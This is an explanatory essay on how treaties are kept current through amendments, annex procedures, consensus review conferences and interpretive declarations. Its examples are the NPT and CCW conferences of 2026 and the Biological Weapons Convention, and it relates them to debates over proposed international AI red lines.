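# Keeping treaties current: review conferences, adjustment procedures, scientific panels and sunset clauses

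## How a treaty changes after it is signed

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. States have used treaties to control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, trade in endangered species and commercial whaling. The relevant science and technology keep changing after a treaty is signed, so drafters have tried several ways to let the rules change too. Some treaties have conferences that review them every few years. Others let states change a technical list by vote without reopening the main text, rely on standing panels of scientists, or include clauses that end a rule unless states renew it.

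Treaties need such devices because drafters who write a rule early may misjudge the danger and ban something harmless. They may miss something that matters. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances left out bromochloromethane, and the amendment controlling it entered into force only in 2002, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003). Drafters may also choose a measure that stops working, such as a limit on the number of missiles, which means much less once one missile can carry ten warheads.

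The same worry underlies the prematurity objection to AI red lines, which are proposed international prohibitions on specified AI behaviours or uses. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal with more than 300 prominent signatories, urges governments to agree on such prohibitions by the end of 2026. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the debate around the appeal is largely about capabilities. According to the objection, states should not ban a capability before it exists and researchers understand it, because a ban based on guesswork will prohibit harmless work, miss the dangerous version and then remain in force. Supporters of red lines accept part of this, and the research agenda *AI Red Lines* concedes that some red lines could be net negative. They can reply that the chance to act may pass if states wait, and that states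 can revise an early rule once they know more. This reply assumes that states do revise their treaties, and that a procedure loose enough to let them correct a rule will not also let them strip it of its force. Older treaties provide evidence on both assumptions.

### From negotiation to entry into force

Government delegates negotiate a text and then adopt it, which settles the wording. Under the general rules in Article 9 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), adoption requires the consent of all the states that drew up the text. At an international conference, however, two thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses a different rule.

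A state usually signs a treaty, obtains the approval its constitution requires (often a vote in parliament), and then ratifies by lodging a formal document with the depositary, the state or organisation that keeps the treaty. Adoption alone does not commit a state to carry out the treaty, and between signature and ratification it has only a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

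A treaty enters into force when enough states have ratified it, and its drafters decide how many, or which, states that requires. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) gives contrasting examples. The founding statute of the International Criminal Court needed 60 ratifications, from any states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by every state listed in one of its annexes, so any one of them can keep it from entering into force.

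All this can take so long that a treaty needs changing before it enters into force. Industrialised states objected to the seabed mining rules in the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, and most of them would not have joined. Because states cannot use a treaty's amendment clause before the treaty enters into force, the UN Secretary-General opened informal consultations in 1990, and states adopted a separate agreement in July 1994. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties Handbook* (2003) explains that states must read this agreement and the mining rules together as a single instrument.

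### Why an amendment binds only the states that accept it

An amendment changes the treaty's text and normally goes through the same steps as the original treaty, including ratification. This is because a treaty binds a state that has agreed to it, and an amended text is a new agreement. Articles 39 to 41 of the Vienna Convention set default rules for treaties that have no amendment rule of their own. Every contracting state must receive the proposal and may take part in the decision and the negotiation. Under Article 40(4), however, the amendment does not bind an existing party that does not join it.

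Suppose states A and B accept an amendment to a treaty and state C does not. The new rule then applies between A and B, while the old rule still applies between C and each of them. If state D joins the treaty later and expresses no other intention, the amended version binds it towards A and B, and the old version binds it towards C. The treaty now has two sets of obligations, and the general rules do not require these to merge.

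An amendment that binds only the states that accept it can produce absurd results. The 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child set up a committee of ten experts, and an amendment raising the number to eighteen entered into force in November 2002, after two thirds of the parties had accepted it. Read literally, the convention then gave the committee eighteen members for the states that had accepted the amendment and ten for the rest. The parties treated the amendment as binding on everybody, which the United Nations handbook on final clauses describes as a practical approach. They had to settle on one number because a committee cannot have two sizes. States feel no comparable pressure when an amendment changes a prohibition, since different versions can apply to different states.

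Article 41 also lets two or more parties modify a treaty among themselves if the treaty does not forbid it, the other parties keep their rights, and the change does not undercut the purpose of the treaty as a whole. They must also notify the other parties. States could probably use this article to adopt a stricter ban among themselves, but probably not to exempt one another from the ban.

Drafters can override all of these rules. An amendment to the UN Charter binds every member once two thirds of the members have adopted and ratified it, provided the five permanent members of the Security Council are among those that ratify. Under the 1992 Chemical Weapons Convention, an amendment is adopted if a majority of all parties vote for it and none votes against. Once every state that voted for it has ratified, it binds all parties, including those that abstained. Still, amendments tend to bind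 only the states that accept them, which the United Nations handbook attributes to governments' reluctance to be bound by rules they never agreed to.

### Votes, silence and annexes

Consensus means adoption without a formal objection from any participating state, so one state can block a decision, but no state has to vote yes. A qualified majority is a threshold above one half, usually two thirds or three quarters. Drafters must also define the group to which the fraction applies. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer counts only parties that vote yes or no, so abstaining has the same effect as being absent. Many treaties combine the two rules by requiring parties to try for consensus first and allowing a vote only as a last resort.

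Under tacit acceptance, a change takes effect on a set date unless enough states object. One objection can be enough, as under a 1958 agreement on vehicle parts, where a change to a technical regulation goes through unless a state applying that regulation objects within three months. Under an opt-out, a state that objects or enters a reservation in time exempts itself, but it does not stop the change for the others. The 1998 Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals works this way for new annexes, which states have a year to refuse.

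An annex, or schedule, is a technical list or table attached to a treaty. States often allow an easier procedure for changing annexes, on the theory that experts can handle technical lists while governments decide principles, but not every annex is treated this way. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, the parties could add new annexes, and later change them, by a three-quarters vote with an opt-out. Changes to the protocol's two original annexes required the full amendment procedure, and a change to the one containing national emission targets also needed the written consent of the state concerned. The Montreal Protocol has a separate category of change, the adjustment, which alters the controls on chemicals already listed and binds all parties without ratification. UNEP lists adjustments separately from the protocol's amendments.

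The default is what happens when the parties cannot agree on a change. Usually the old text stays in force, but a treaty with a time limit can expire. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union was limited to 15 years unless the two sides agreed to extend it by five years. No extension followed, and the treaty expired in December 2009.

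States can update a treaty by changing its text, changing an annex, or agreeing on what the existing text means. An agreement on meaning needs no ratification because it does not change the text. Under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of a later agreement between the parties about its meaning, and of later practice that shows such an agreement. Suppose a treaty bans "poisonous weapons" and a laboratory invents a new toxin. The parties can agree that the ban covers it, with immediate effect. They could not plausibly agree that the ban covers landmines; to ban those, they would have to amend the treaty. Many cases are less clear, and a state that dislikes an agreed reading can always claim that the others have amended the treaty without its consent.

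### Four questions, and what counts as weakening

Procedures for changing treaties differ in dozens of details. Four questions bring out the differences that matter most for an early rule:

- **Who may start a change?** Under a 2000 protocol on children in armed conflict any party may propose an amendment, but the conference to discuss it meets only if a third of the parties say within four months that they want one. A good proposal can die there.
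- **What vote does the change need?** This includes any ratification that has to follow the vote.
- **Do tightening and loosening need the same vote?** Most clauses make no distinction. Nothing stops drafters from making one.
- **What stays in force if nobody agrees?** The old rule may continue, or it may lapse.

Answering the third question requires a definition of weakening. A change weakens a treaty if it lowers the standard that states must meet, narrows what the rule covers, reduces the number of states bound, or lets the rule lapse. Raising the standard through an amendment that only half the parties accept is not weakening, because the other half are still bound by the old rule. The definition does not judge whether a change is wise, so removing a harmless item from a banned list counts as weakening even if it is the right decision, because the rule then covers less. Technology can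 also reduce a rule's practical reach without any change to the text, and no voting procedure will register that.

### An invented ban with 90 parties

Suppose 90 states are party to a ban, and someone proposes a change to it. The table gives the votes needed under each rule, assuming the fractions apply to parties present and voting.

| Rule | Yes votes needed if all 90 vote | States that can block | Yes votes needed if only 70 vote | States that can block |
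|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | none, but no objection | 1 | none, but no objection | 1 |
| Two thirds | 60 | 31 | 47 | 24 |
| Three quarters | 68 | 23 | 53 | 18 |

If all 90 parties to a treaty vote on a proposal to tighten its ban, with 65 in favor and 25 against, the proposal passes under a two-thirds rule. It fails under a three-quarters rule, by three votes, and under consensus. The results would be the same if the 65 states wanted to loosen the ban instead. A high threshold therefore makes the existing text as hard to improve as it is to damage. Drafters who are more concerned about damage can require two thirds to tighten the ban and three quarters to loosen it. The 65 states could then tighten the ban but not loosen it.

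When a treaty requires consensus, the effect of one state's veto depends on what happens if the parties don't agree. In a treaty with 90 parties, one state can keep a ban in force against the wishes of the other 89 if the ban continues until the parties change it. If the ban instead expires after ten years unless the parties renew it, that state can end it by blocking renewal.

An amendment that wins the vote may still need ratification before it enters into force. Suppose two thirds of the parties must ratify it, and it binds only those that accept it. With 90 parties, it needs 60 ratifications. But if the treaty does not say at which date to count the parties, the UN Secretary-General, as depositary, counts however many there are at the time, a practice that the United Nations *Treaty Handbook* traces back at least to 1973. If 15 more states join before the sixtieth ratification arrives,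 the treaty has 105 parties and the amendment needs 70 ratifications. The new parties can help reach that number by accepting the amendment, but if they do nothing, their joining makes the treaty harder to amend.

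## Review conferences that decide by consensus

Amending a treaty is slow, so many treaties also provide for review conferences, periodic meetings at which the parties assess how the treaty is working and agree on what to do next. The best-known are those of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. Five of them (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) may possess nuclear weapons but must pursue disarmament, and the rest promise never to acquire any.

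Article VIII(3) of the NPT required a conference five years after the treaty entered into force, to review whether the parties were fulfilling its purposes and provisions. It also lets a majority of the parties call for further conferences at five-year intervals, and the parties have met roughly that often. A successful conference ends with a final document, in which the parties assess progress and promise further steps. The document is a political commitment that needs no ratification and does not change the treaty's text. The parties can use it to record an agreed reading of a provision, but not to admit a sixth nuclear-weapon state or to extend the treaty to missiles.

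Changing the text of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires an amendment, which is hard to pass. Any party may propose one, and a third of the parties (64 today) can require a conference to consider it. Adoption takes the votes of a majority of all parties, or 96. That majority must include all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, at the time of the vote. The amendment enters into force only after the same combination of states ratifies it, and it binds only the states that ratify. The parties have never amended the treaty. Any one of several dozen governments could block an amendment, and a state that tried to improve one article would probably prompt others to seek changes to the rest.

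The review conference is the main way of keeping the NPT current. The treaty does not require the parties to adopt final documents by consensus, but they have always done so.

### The record since 1975

| Year | Agreed final document? | Main issue that blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | |
| 1980 | No | Nuclear disarmament, including a test ban |
| 1985 | Yes | |
| 1990 | No | A nuclear test ban |
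| 1995 | No agreed review, though the parties took separate decisions, including one to extend the treaty | Nuclear disarmament |
| 2000 | Yes | |
| 2005 | No | The agenda, earlier disarmament promises and the Middle East |
| 2010 | Yes | |
| 2015 | No | A proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 | No | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant |
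| 2026 | No | Wording on Iran's nuclear programme |

The parties have agreed on a final document at four of eleven conferences. Until 2015, a success usually followed a failure. As Elbahtimy (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, the three failures since then are the first such run in the treaty's history.

According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States prevented consensus at the 2015 NPT review conference and Russia did so in 2022. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) argues that each of the last three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and that the parties should stop focusing their reviews on such issues. None of the three disputes required the parties to decide whether the NPT's own rules were out of date.

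### The nuclear conference of 2026

The eleventh conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft unusually early and went through four versions trying to find a text that nobody would oppose. Each round of bargaining removed some of the content. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the fourth version no longer contained statements on the urgency of disarmament, criticism of states that were modernising and expanding their arsenals, a call for a successor to the last US–Russian arms control treaty, or any mention of North Korea. Viet also dropped a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, one of the few passages in the drafts that dealt with a new technology.

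The parts on the review process shrank too. Earlier drafts would have had the nuclear-weapon states present reports on their own compliance in every review cycle and discuss them in an open session. Elbahtimy notes that the final draft confined this to the next cycle, removed the interactive discussion, and moved the reports to an undefined "private plenary".

One paragraph was still in square brackets, which mark wording that delegates have not agreed on. In it, the parties would have expressed serious concern about unresolved breaches of inspection agreements and declared that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats speaking anonymously told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and also objected that the conference president had cut an earlier passage condemning US and Israeli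 attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities that were under IAEA inspection.

A president can put a draft forward for adoption, which forces any state that objects to block it in front of everyone. Few delegations want to do that. Viet chose not to put the draft forward. He told reporters that he had wanted to preserve his neutrality, and that no state had blocked consensus because he had seen that there was none to block. His decision spared the delegations a public confrontation, but it also meant that no government had to take formal responsibility for the failure, although several blamed one another.

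The delegates then failed to agree even on procedure. The United States proposed adopting the draft's seven paragraphs on strengthening the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported the idea, Russia rejected it, and China objected to picking out one part of a package. The president concluded that there was no consensus on this either. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which the president himself asked for the procedural decision and Russia, China and Iran blocked it. A Dutch-led proposal to shorten the cycle and hold the next conference in 2030 had already failed to win enough support. When the parties meet again in 2031, they will have gone 21 years without an agreed final document.

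### Adding a protocol: the ban on blinding lasers

A review conference can do more when the treaty allows for additions. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, has a short main text of general provisions and now has five protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and lasers. States choose which protocols to accept. When a new weapon appears, the parties can write a new protocol without changing the older ones, and a review conference is the natural place to adopt it or start work on it. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) records that the parties agreed at the first review conference to consider meeting every five years.

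In 1995 that first conference also produced the convention's main success, Protocol IV, which prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to permanently blind the unaided eye. Lasers built for other military purposes, such as measuring the distance to a target, remain legal even if they happen to blind someone. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), stresses that states banned blinding laser weapons before their use became widespread.

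The ban on blinding lasers is a counterexample to the prematurity objection. States prohibited the weapon early, by consensus, and defined it narrowly enough to leave other lasers alone. But it may have been an unusually easy case, because armed forces gave up only lasers designed to blind and no major power had built its plans around blinding people. It therefore doesn't show that states can agree by consensus on an early ban when the leading developers want the weapon.

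### The conventional weapons conference of 2026

The parties tested this with lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The 2016 review conference set up a group of governmental experts on these weapons. The group's most recent mandate, reproduced in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, in time for the Seventh Review Conference in Geneva that November.

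Most governments wanted to go further. In October the UN General Assembly had called for negotiations on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Before the Geneva conference opened, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it launch treaty negotiations. Around 100 of the 128 parties wanted binding rules soon, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

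The CCW's parties decide by consensus, whereas the General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote. On the first day, 16 November, Russia kept the conference from adopting an agenda by objecting to the presence of observers such as the European Union and campaign groups. The delegates continued informally behind closed doors. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes the same tactic at the parties' annual meeting two years earlier.

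Several states besides Russia resisted binding rules. The United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Politico report in which two EU diplomats also named the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel. France wanted a partly binding document, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. It is therefore too simple to say that one state overruled all the others, even though one state could have done so.

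Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the final two days. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but he gives the most detailed account of how the text changed:

- A majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
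- On Friday afternoon a new draft offered a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law. Delegates were unsure what such a thing was.
- During the night the protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

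Delegates announced the deal on Saturday, 21 November. It gives a group of governmental experts two years to draft an instrument by consensus and recommend its legal status. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty had softened their position in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

The new mandate is a small advance on the previous one. The experts must now produce an instrument rather than just elements of one, and Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reports that they may recommend a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement". But the parties will need consensus again in 2028, twelve years after they set up the expert group, to give the instrument any legal force.

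The conference also failed at its basic task of reviewing how states were implementing the convention and its existing protocols. Nakamitsu expressed disappointment that procedural disagreements had prevented this review, and noted that conflicts and civilian casualties were increasing. A dispute about a possible future rule had kept the parties from examining whether states were obeying the existing ones.

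### Whether failed reviews damage a treaty

Diplomats often warn that failed review conferences weaken a treaty. Before the 2026 conference, Viet said that the NPT might lose its credibility if there was another failure, and afterwards he described the third failure as disastrous for the regime. The US delegate suggested that the review process might have lost its relevance. Elbahtimy rejects the argument that the treaty can do without agreed documents, which he considers self-soothing. He argues that a treaty's strength comes from its political authority and from states' willingness to keep investing in it, so repeated failures weaken it even if its wording stays the same.

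Nakamitsu pointed out on the closing day that all the legal obligations under the NPT remain. Non-nuclear states must still refrain from acquiring nuclear weapons and accept inspections, whether or not the conference agrees on a summary. A failed review therefore does not weaken the treaty by the definition given earlier.

The historical evidence gives the warnings only modest support. Failed conferences in 1980 and 1990 did not stop the parties from extending the treaty indefinitely in 1995. North Korea, the only state to announce its withdrawal, did so in 2003, less than three years after a successful conference. Chatham House is worried about the treaty's future but still calls its record on non-proliferation impressive, because far fewer states have nuclear weapons than analysts feared in the 1960s. This history does not prove that three consecutive failures are harmless, since that has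 never happened before. It is also hard to tell whether failed conferences weaken the treaty or only reflect existing strains, because the conflicts that wreck a conference, such as the wars in Ukraine and Iran, would strain the treaty even without review conferences.

An agreed document can also weaken earlier commitments. Chatham House judged that even the 2026 draft was a significant retreat from them, because the nuclear-weapon states had forced out language calling on them to begin disarmament talks. If the parties had adopted the draft, it would have become their latest joint statement. Because they did not, states that want disarmament can still point to the promises of 2000 and 2010, and may be better off than if the draft had been adopted.

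When a review conference fails, the treaty's prohibition survives, but the parties clearly lose the chance to bring the treaty up to date. Viet complained at the close that the NPT was an old treaty whose mechanics had not been updated for some 26 years. The parties could have agreed on a common position on human control over nuclear weapons, but they have none.

### The case for and against consensus

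Critics of consensus can point to Geneva, where around 100 countries wanted binding rules and a handful of others blocked even the word "negotiate". The consensus requirement also affects what supporters of binding rules ask for. Delegates can end up with a useless text if they keep deleting paragraphs until nobody objects, and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom reports that Belgium warned the expert group against such a "consensus spree".

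Defenders of consensus argue that a rule on nuclear arms does not reduce arsenals if the nuclear-weapon states reject it, and that a rule on autonomous weapons likewise needs the countries that build them. Consensus assures these countries that the others cannot outvote them, which gives them a reason to join the treaty, stay in it and keep attending. HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* paraphrases Brazil's ambassador, who was himself pressing for negotiations, as saying that some countries have the power and others have the majority. When the majority goes ahead alone, powerful countries may stay out, as they did with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Supporters of that ban negotiated it outside the CCW because they thought the convention's own mines protocol was too weak. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China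 did not.

However, a protocol to the CCW binds only the states that accept it, so Russia does not need a veto to protect itself from new obligations. If it were outvoted on autonomous weapons, it could still refuse the result. In practice, the veto lets Russia stop other states from agreeing on rules for themselves within the convention, and so spares it the pressure that such rules would create. Avoiding that pressure is a much weaker justification for the veto than protecting a state from duties it never accepted.

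Supporters may also have a way around it. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, reads Article 8 of the CCW as allowing any party to propose a new protocol in writing. If a majority of the parties (65 or more) agree, the UN Secretary-General must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. On that reading, the roughly 100 supporters are already enough to call one. They would still have to settle how the conference makes decisions, and they could not make the leading military powers accept the result.

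The value of consensus also depends on which rules apply when states fail to agree. The NPT already contains a strong prohibition, and a veto mostly keeps it in place. No treaty rule deals specifically with autonomous weapons yet, so only the general law of war applies, and states that prefer this can block a specific rule for as long as they keep objecting.

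## Broad prohibitions updated by interpretation: the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) also has review conferences that decide by consensus, but a deadlock there does less harm to the main rule, which already covers techniques invented after states signed it. The convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), it was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and it now has 189 parties. The drafters banned biological weapons by purpose. They could not have listed the methods biologists use today, because genetic engineering had barely begun in 1972.

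### A ban without a list

Under Article I, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain two kinds of things:

- microbes, other biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes;
- weapons, and equipment or delivery systems, whose design is meant for using these agents or toxins in war or for any other hostile purpose.

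The Biological Weapons Convention uses a general purpose criterion, which defines the prohibition by the purpose of an activity instead of by a list of banned items. It bans no germ outright, so a laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to develop a vaccine, but an army may not keep them to fill bombs. Quantity also matters, because a vaccine researcher can easily justify a few grams but would struggle to justify a tonne. The prohibition also covers any agent invented in the future if someone makes it without a peaceful purpose.

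Article I also covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". Toxins are poisons produced by living organisms, but chemists can also synthesize some of them. ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* explains that the ban covers both natural and synthetic toxins, and that the parties have not disputed the definition since they signed. A list of banned strains would have needed a new entry for every altered strain, and weapon makers could have used it to see which strains were still legal. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the same criterion but adds lists of chemicals, mainly so that inspectors know where to look.

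### How the parties record a shared reading

Article XII required only one review conference, five years after the convention entered into force, at which the parties were to take account of new scientific and technological developments. The parties arranged every later conference themselves. In 1991 they recommended holding one at least every five years, according to *Background information document submitted by the Implementation Support Unit* (2018), a history by the convention's small secretariat.

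At a full review, delegates go through the convention article by article and adopt a final declaration by consensus. The parties use the term "additional understandings and agreements" for passages that interpret an article or explain how states should carry it out. The secretariat collects these passages so that delegates can build on what earlier conferences agreed. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists one such collection among the background papers for the 2022 conference.

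By the second review conference, in 1986, biologists could move genes between species, and governments worried that someone would use the technique to build worse weapons. The conference's declaration listed genetic engineering among its concerns and confirmed that Article I applied to it. The BWC Implementation Support Unit summarises the conclusion more broadly, saying that the convention covers all relevant current and future developments in science and technology.

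Because of this, the parties could discuss the risks of synthetic biology without first arguing about whether the ban applied. Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts or whole organisms, often from manufactured DNA. A draft report for the parties' annual meeting, published by the United Nations (2012), lists it with gene synthesis and bioinformatics among the advances the parties had reviewed. The same is true of mirror biology, the attempt to build organisms from molecules that are mirror images of those in known life. UNODA lists a briefing on mirror biology for delegates in August 2026. A mirror bacterium made as a weapon would be illegal without any change to the convention.

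A third example is the use of biological weapons, which Article I does not mention. The 1925 Geneva Protocol already banned their use in war, but many states had joined it while reserving the right to retaliate. According to the BioWeapons Prevention Project, which reports on the convention's meetings, some people saw the omission from Article I as a significant weakness. In 1996 the fourth review conference declared that the convention effectively prohibits use, and later conferences repeated this. The reasoning was that a state cannot use a biological weapon without first possessing one, and Article I already bans possession.

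### What legal weight these readings have

The declarations carry legal weight because of the rule on later agreements in Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, says in its commentary that the parties must be aware of a common understanding and accept it. The commission calls such an agreement an authentic means of interpretation because it comes from the states that made the treaty. A declaration that no delegation opposed at a conference open to all parties is good evidence of such an agreement. It is not a new treaty, and a court would have to consider it but not necessarily follow it.

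The declaration on use is fairly secure legally because every use of a biological weapon involves a breach of the existing text, although one could object that restoring a word the drafters left out amounts to an amendment. Iran formally proposed an amendment in 1996, but under Article XI it would have bound only the states that accepted it, creating two versions of the ban. The declaration avoided this. The parties could not create a duty to admit foreign inspectors by declaration, since the convention does not mention inspectors.

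Any party can propose or block an interpretation, whether it would narrow the ban or clarify it. If the parties cannot agree, Article I and the earlier understandings stay as they are. In 2022, a dispute about how to describe recent allegations of weapons research kept the parties from agreeing on an article-by-article review, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). The conference left the ban's coverage of new techniques unchanged.

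### When the same germ serves defence and attack

Suppose a military laboratory alters anthrax bacteria so that the existing vaccine no longer works against them. Its scientists say that an enemy might do the same and that they need the strain to develop a better vaccine. Article I allows this because the purpose is protective, but the same strain would be very useful in an attack. Nobody disputes that the convention applies to the strain. Whether the laboratory has broken the convention depends on why it made the strain and how much it keeps. An inspector can measure only the amount, and even that proves little, because bacteria multiply and a small sample can become a large stock within days.

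In 2001, American newspapers revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs, using harmless substitutes. US officials called the work defensive. Critics replied that Article I makes an exception for protective purposes for agents but not for weapons. The officials' best answer is that the article bans only devices designed for hostile purposes, and that a copy built to study a threat is not one. The text supports both arguments, so even a broad prohibition leaves some cases unclear.

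Tools raise a similar difficulty. The chair of the August 2026 talks on strengthening the convention opened them by pointing to reports that researchers had used artificial intelligence to design viruses not seen in nature, according to CBW Events' daily account, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Article I clearly covers such a virus if someone makes it as a weapon. It probably does not cover the software, which is not an agent and, if scientists built it for general research, is not equipment designed for hostile use.

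The Soviet Union committed the worst known breach of the convention. After joining, it built the largest biological weapons programme in history and hid much of it inside a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992. A more precise definition would have made no difference, because the Soviet government knew it was breaking the rule and other governments could not prove it.

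The convention's members still have no reliable way to decide whether a state has complied. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the Security Council as the final arbitrator on alleged breaches. The World Health Organization and the UN's food and animal health partners can help clarify a suspicious outbreak, but they do not rule on compliance. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories and asked the Council to investigate. Both countries described the laboratories as public health facilities. Only China voted with Russia; the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Even with more support the request would have failed, because the United States, one of the accused states, could veto it.

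### The verification protocol that failed in 2001

The parties have known about this weakness for decades. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information every year on relevant laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks, so that fewer activities would look suspicious. In 1991 they added vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. These reports can reassure governments that already trust one another somewhat, but a state hiding a programme can leave it out.

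The 1991 conference also asked a group of experts, known as VEREX, to examine ways of checking compliance, and the group identified 21 measures. Some, such as satellite surveillance and the study of scientific publications, would not require access to a site, while sampling, interviews with staff, permanent monitoring by instruments and others would. The experts concluded in 1993 that some measures would strengthen the convention and that the measures could be useful "to varying degrees", but they did not promise that inspectors would detect violations.

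The parties had agreed that a majority could call a special conference to examine these findings, so no single state could block it. A majority did so, and in 1994 the conference set up an Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding instrument. The group worked from 1995 to 2001. Its draft protocol would have created an international organisation whose inspectors could visit declared facilities and investigate suspicious ones. Delegates disagreed about export controls and how intrusive the visits should be.

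In April 2001 the group's chair proposed compromises on all the open points. The United States rejected the protocol that July, arguing that inspections would not detect a determined violator and would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. The group ended its last session in August without agreeing on a protocol or a report on its work. The review conference that autumn also failed to adopt a final report, and adjourned for a year. In 2002 delegates settled for annual meetings on topics such as national laws and codes of conduct for scientists.

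The parties ended up with no inspections of any kind. The American objection had some force, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment, and a visit may find nothing even if the suspicion is correct. Regular visits would still have made a large hidden programme riskier and more expensive to run, and given honest states a way to answer accusations, without every visit having to produce proof.

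### The working group of 2022 to 2026

The 2022 conference failed to agree on its review of the articles, but it created a Working Group on strengthening the convention, which put verification back on the agenda after 21 years. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reproduces the group's mandate, which covers seven subjects, including verification, scientific developments and assistance to states, and allows for "possible legally-binding measures". The group works by consensus. The conference gave it 60 days of meetings over four years and urged it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible.

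In December 2025, CBW Events reported that delegates had agreed on around half of the draft report. By the close of the ninth session, on 21 August 2026, they had agreed on 93.5% of the text, either in a formal session or informally, according to the chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, in a United Nations transcript. He said the last steps were the problem, as in climbing the Himalayas.

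The percentage makes the group look closer to success than it is. Even the green text is provisional, and states can abandon it if they do not agree on the whole report. The yellow text is less secure still. When Meyer asked delegates on the first day to confirm what they had accepted informally, someone objected to the very first paragraph. What remains is also the most difficult part:

- **Consensus.** Delegates disagree about whether the bodies that the report would create, among them a mechanism for scientific advice, must decide by consensus. Meyer set the question aside on the first day, and on the last day Russia and Germany were still arguing over a paragraph that depended on it.
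- **Trade.** Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them biological equipment or materials. Exporting countries want to keep the final decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes this issue as deeply contested.
- **Money.** The United States objected to letting donors that are not parties, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for assistance. The Netherlands had said the day before that it would probably not contribute if the EU could not.

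Delegates can make only modest progress on verification in this round, because the report would create another working group to discuss inspections rather than set them up. On the fourth day they were still divided over what the group should discuss and whether any resulting arrangements could be binding, but they settled most of the list of topics on the fifth. Earlier in the week, the United States had raised questions about the words "legally-binding", although President Trump had promised American leadership on enforcing the convention a year before (Saric, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2025, *Science Diplomacy to Reinforce the Biological Weapons Convention*).

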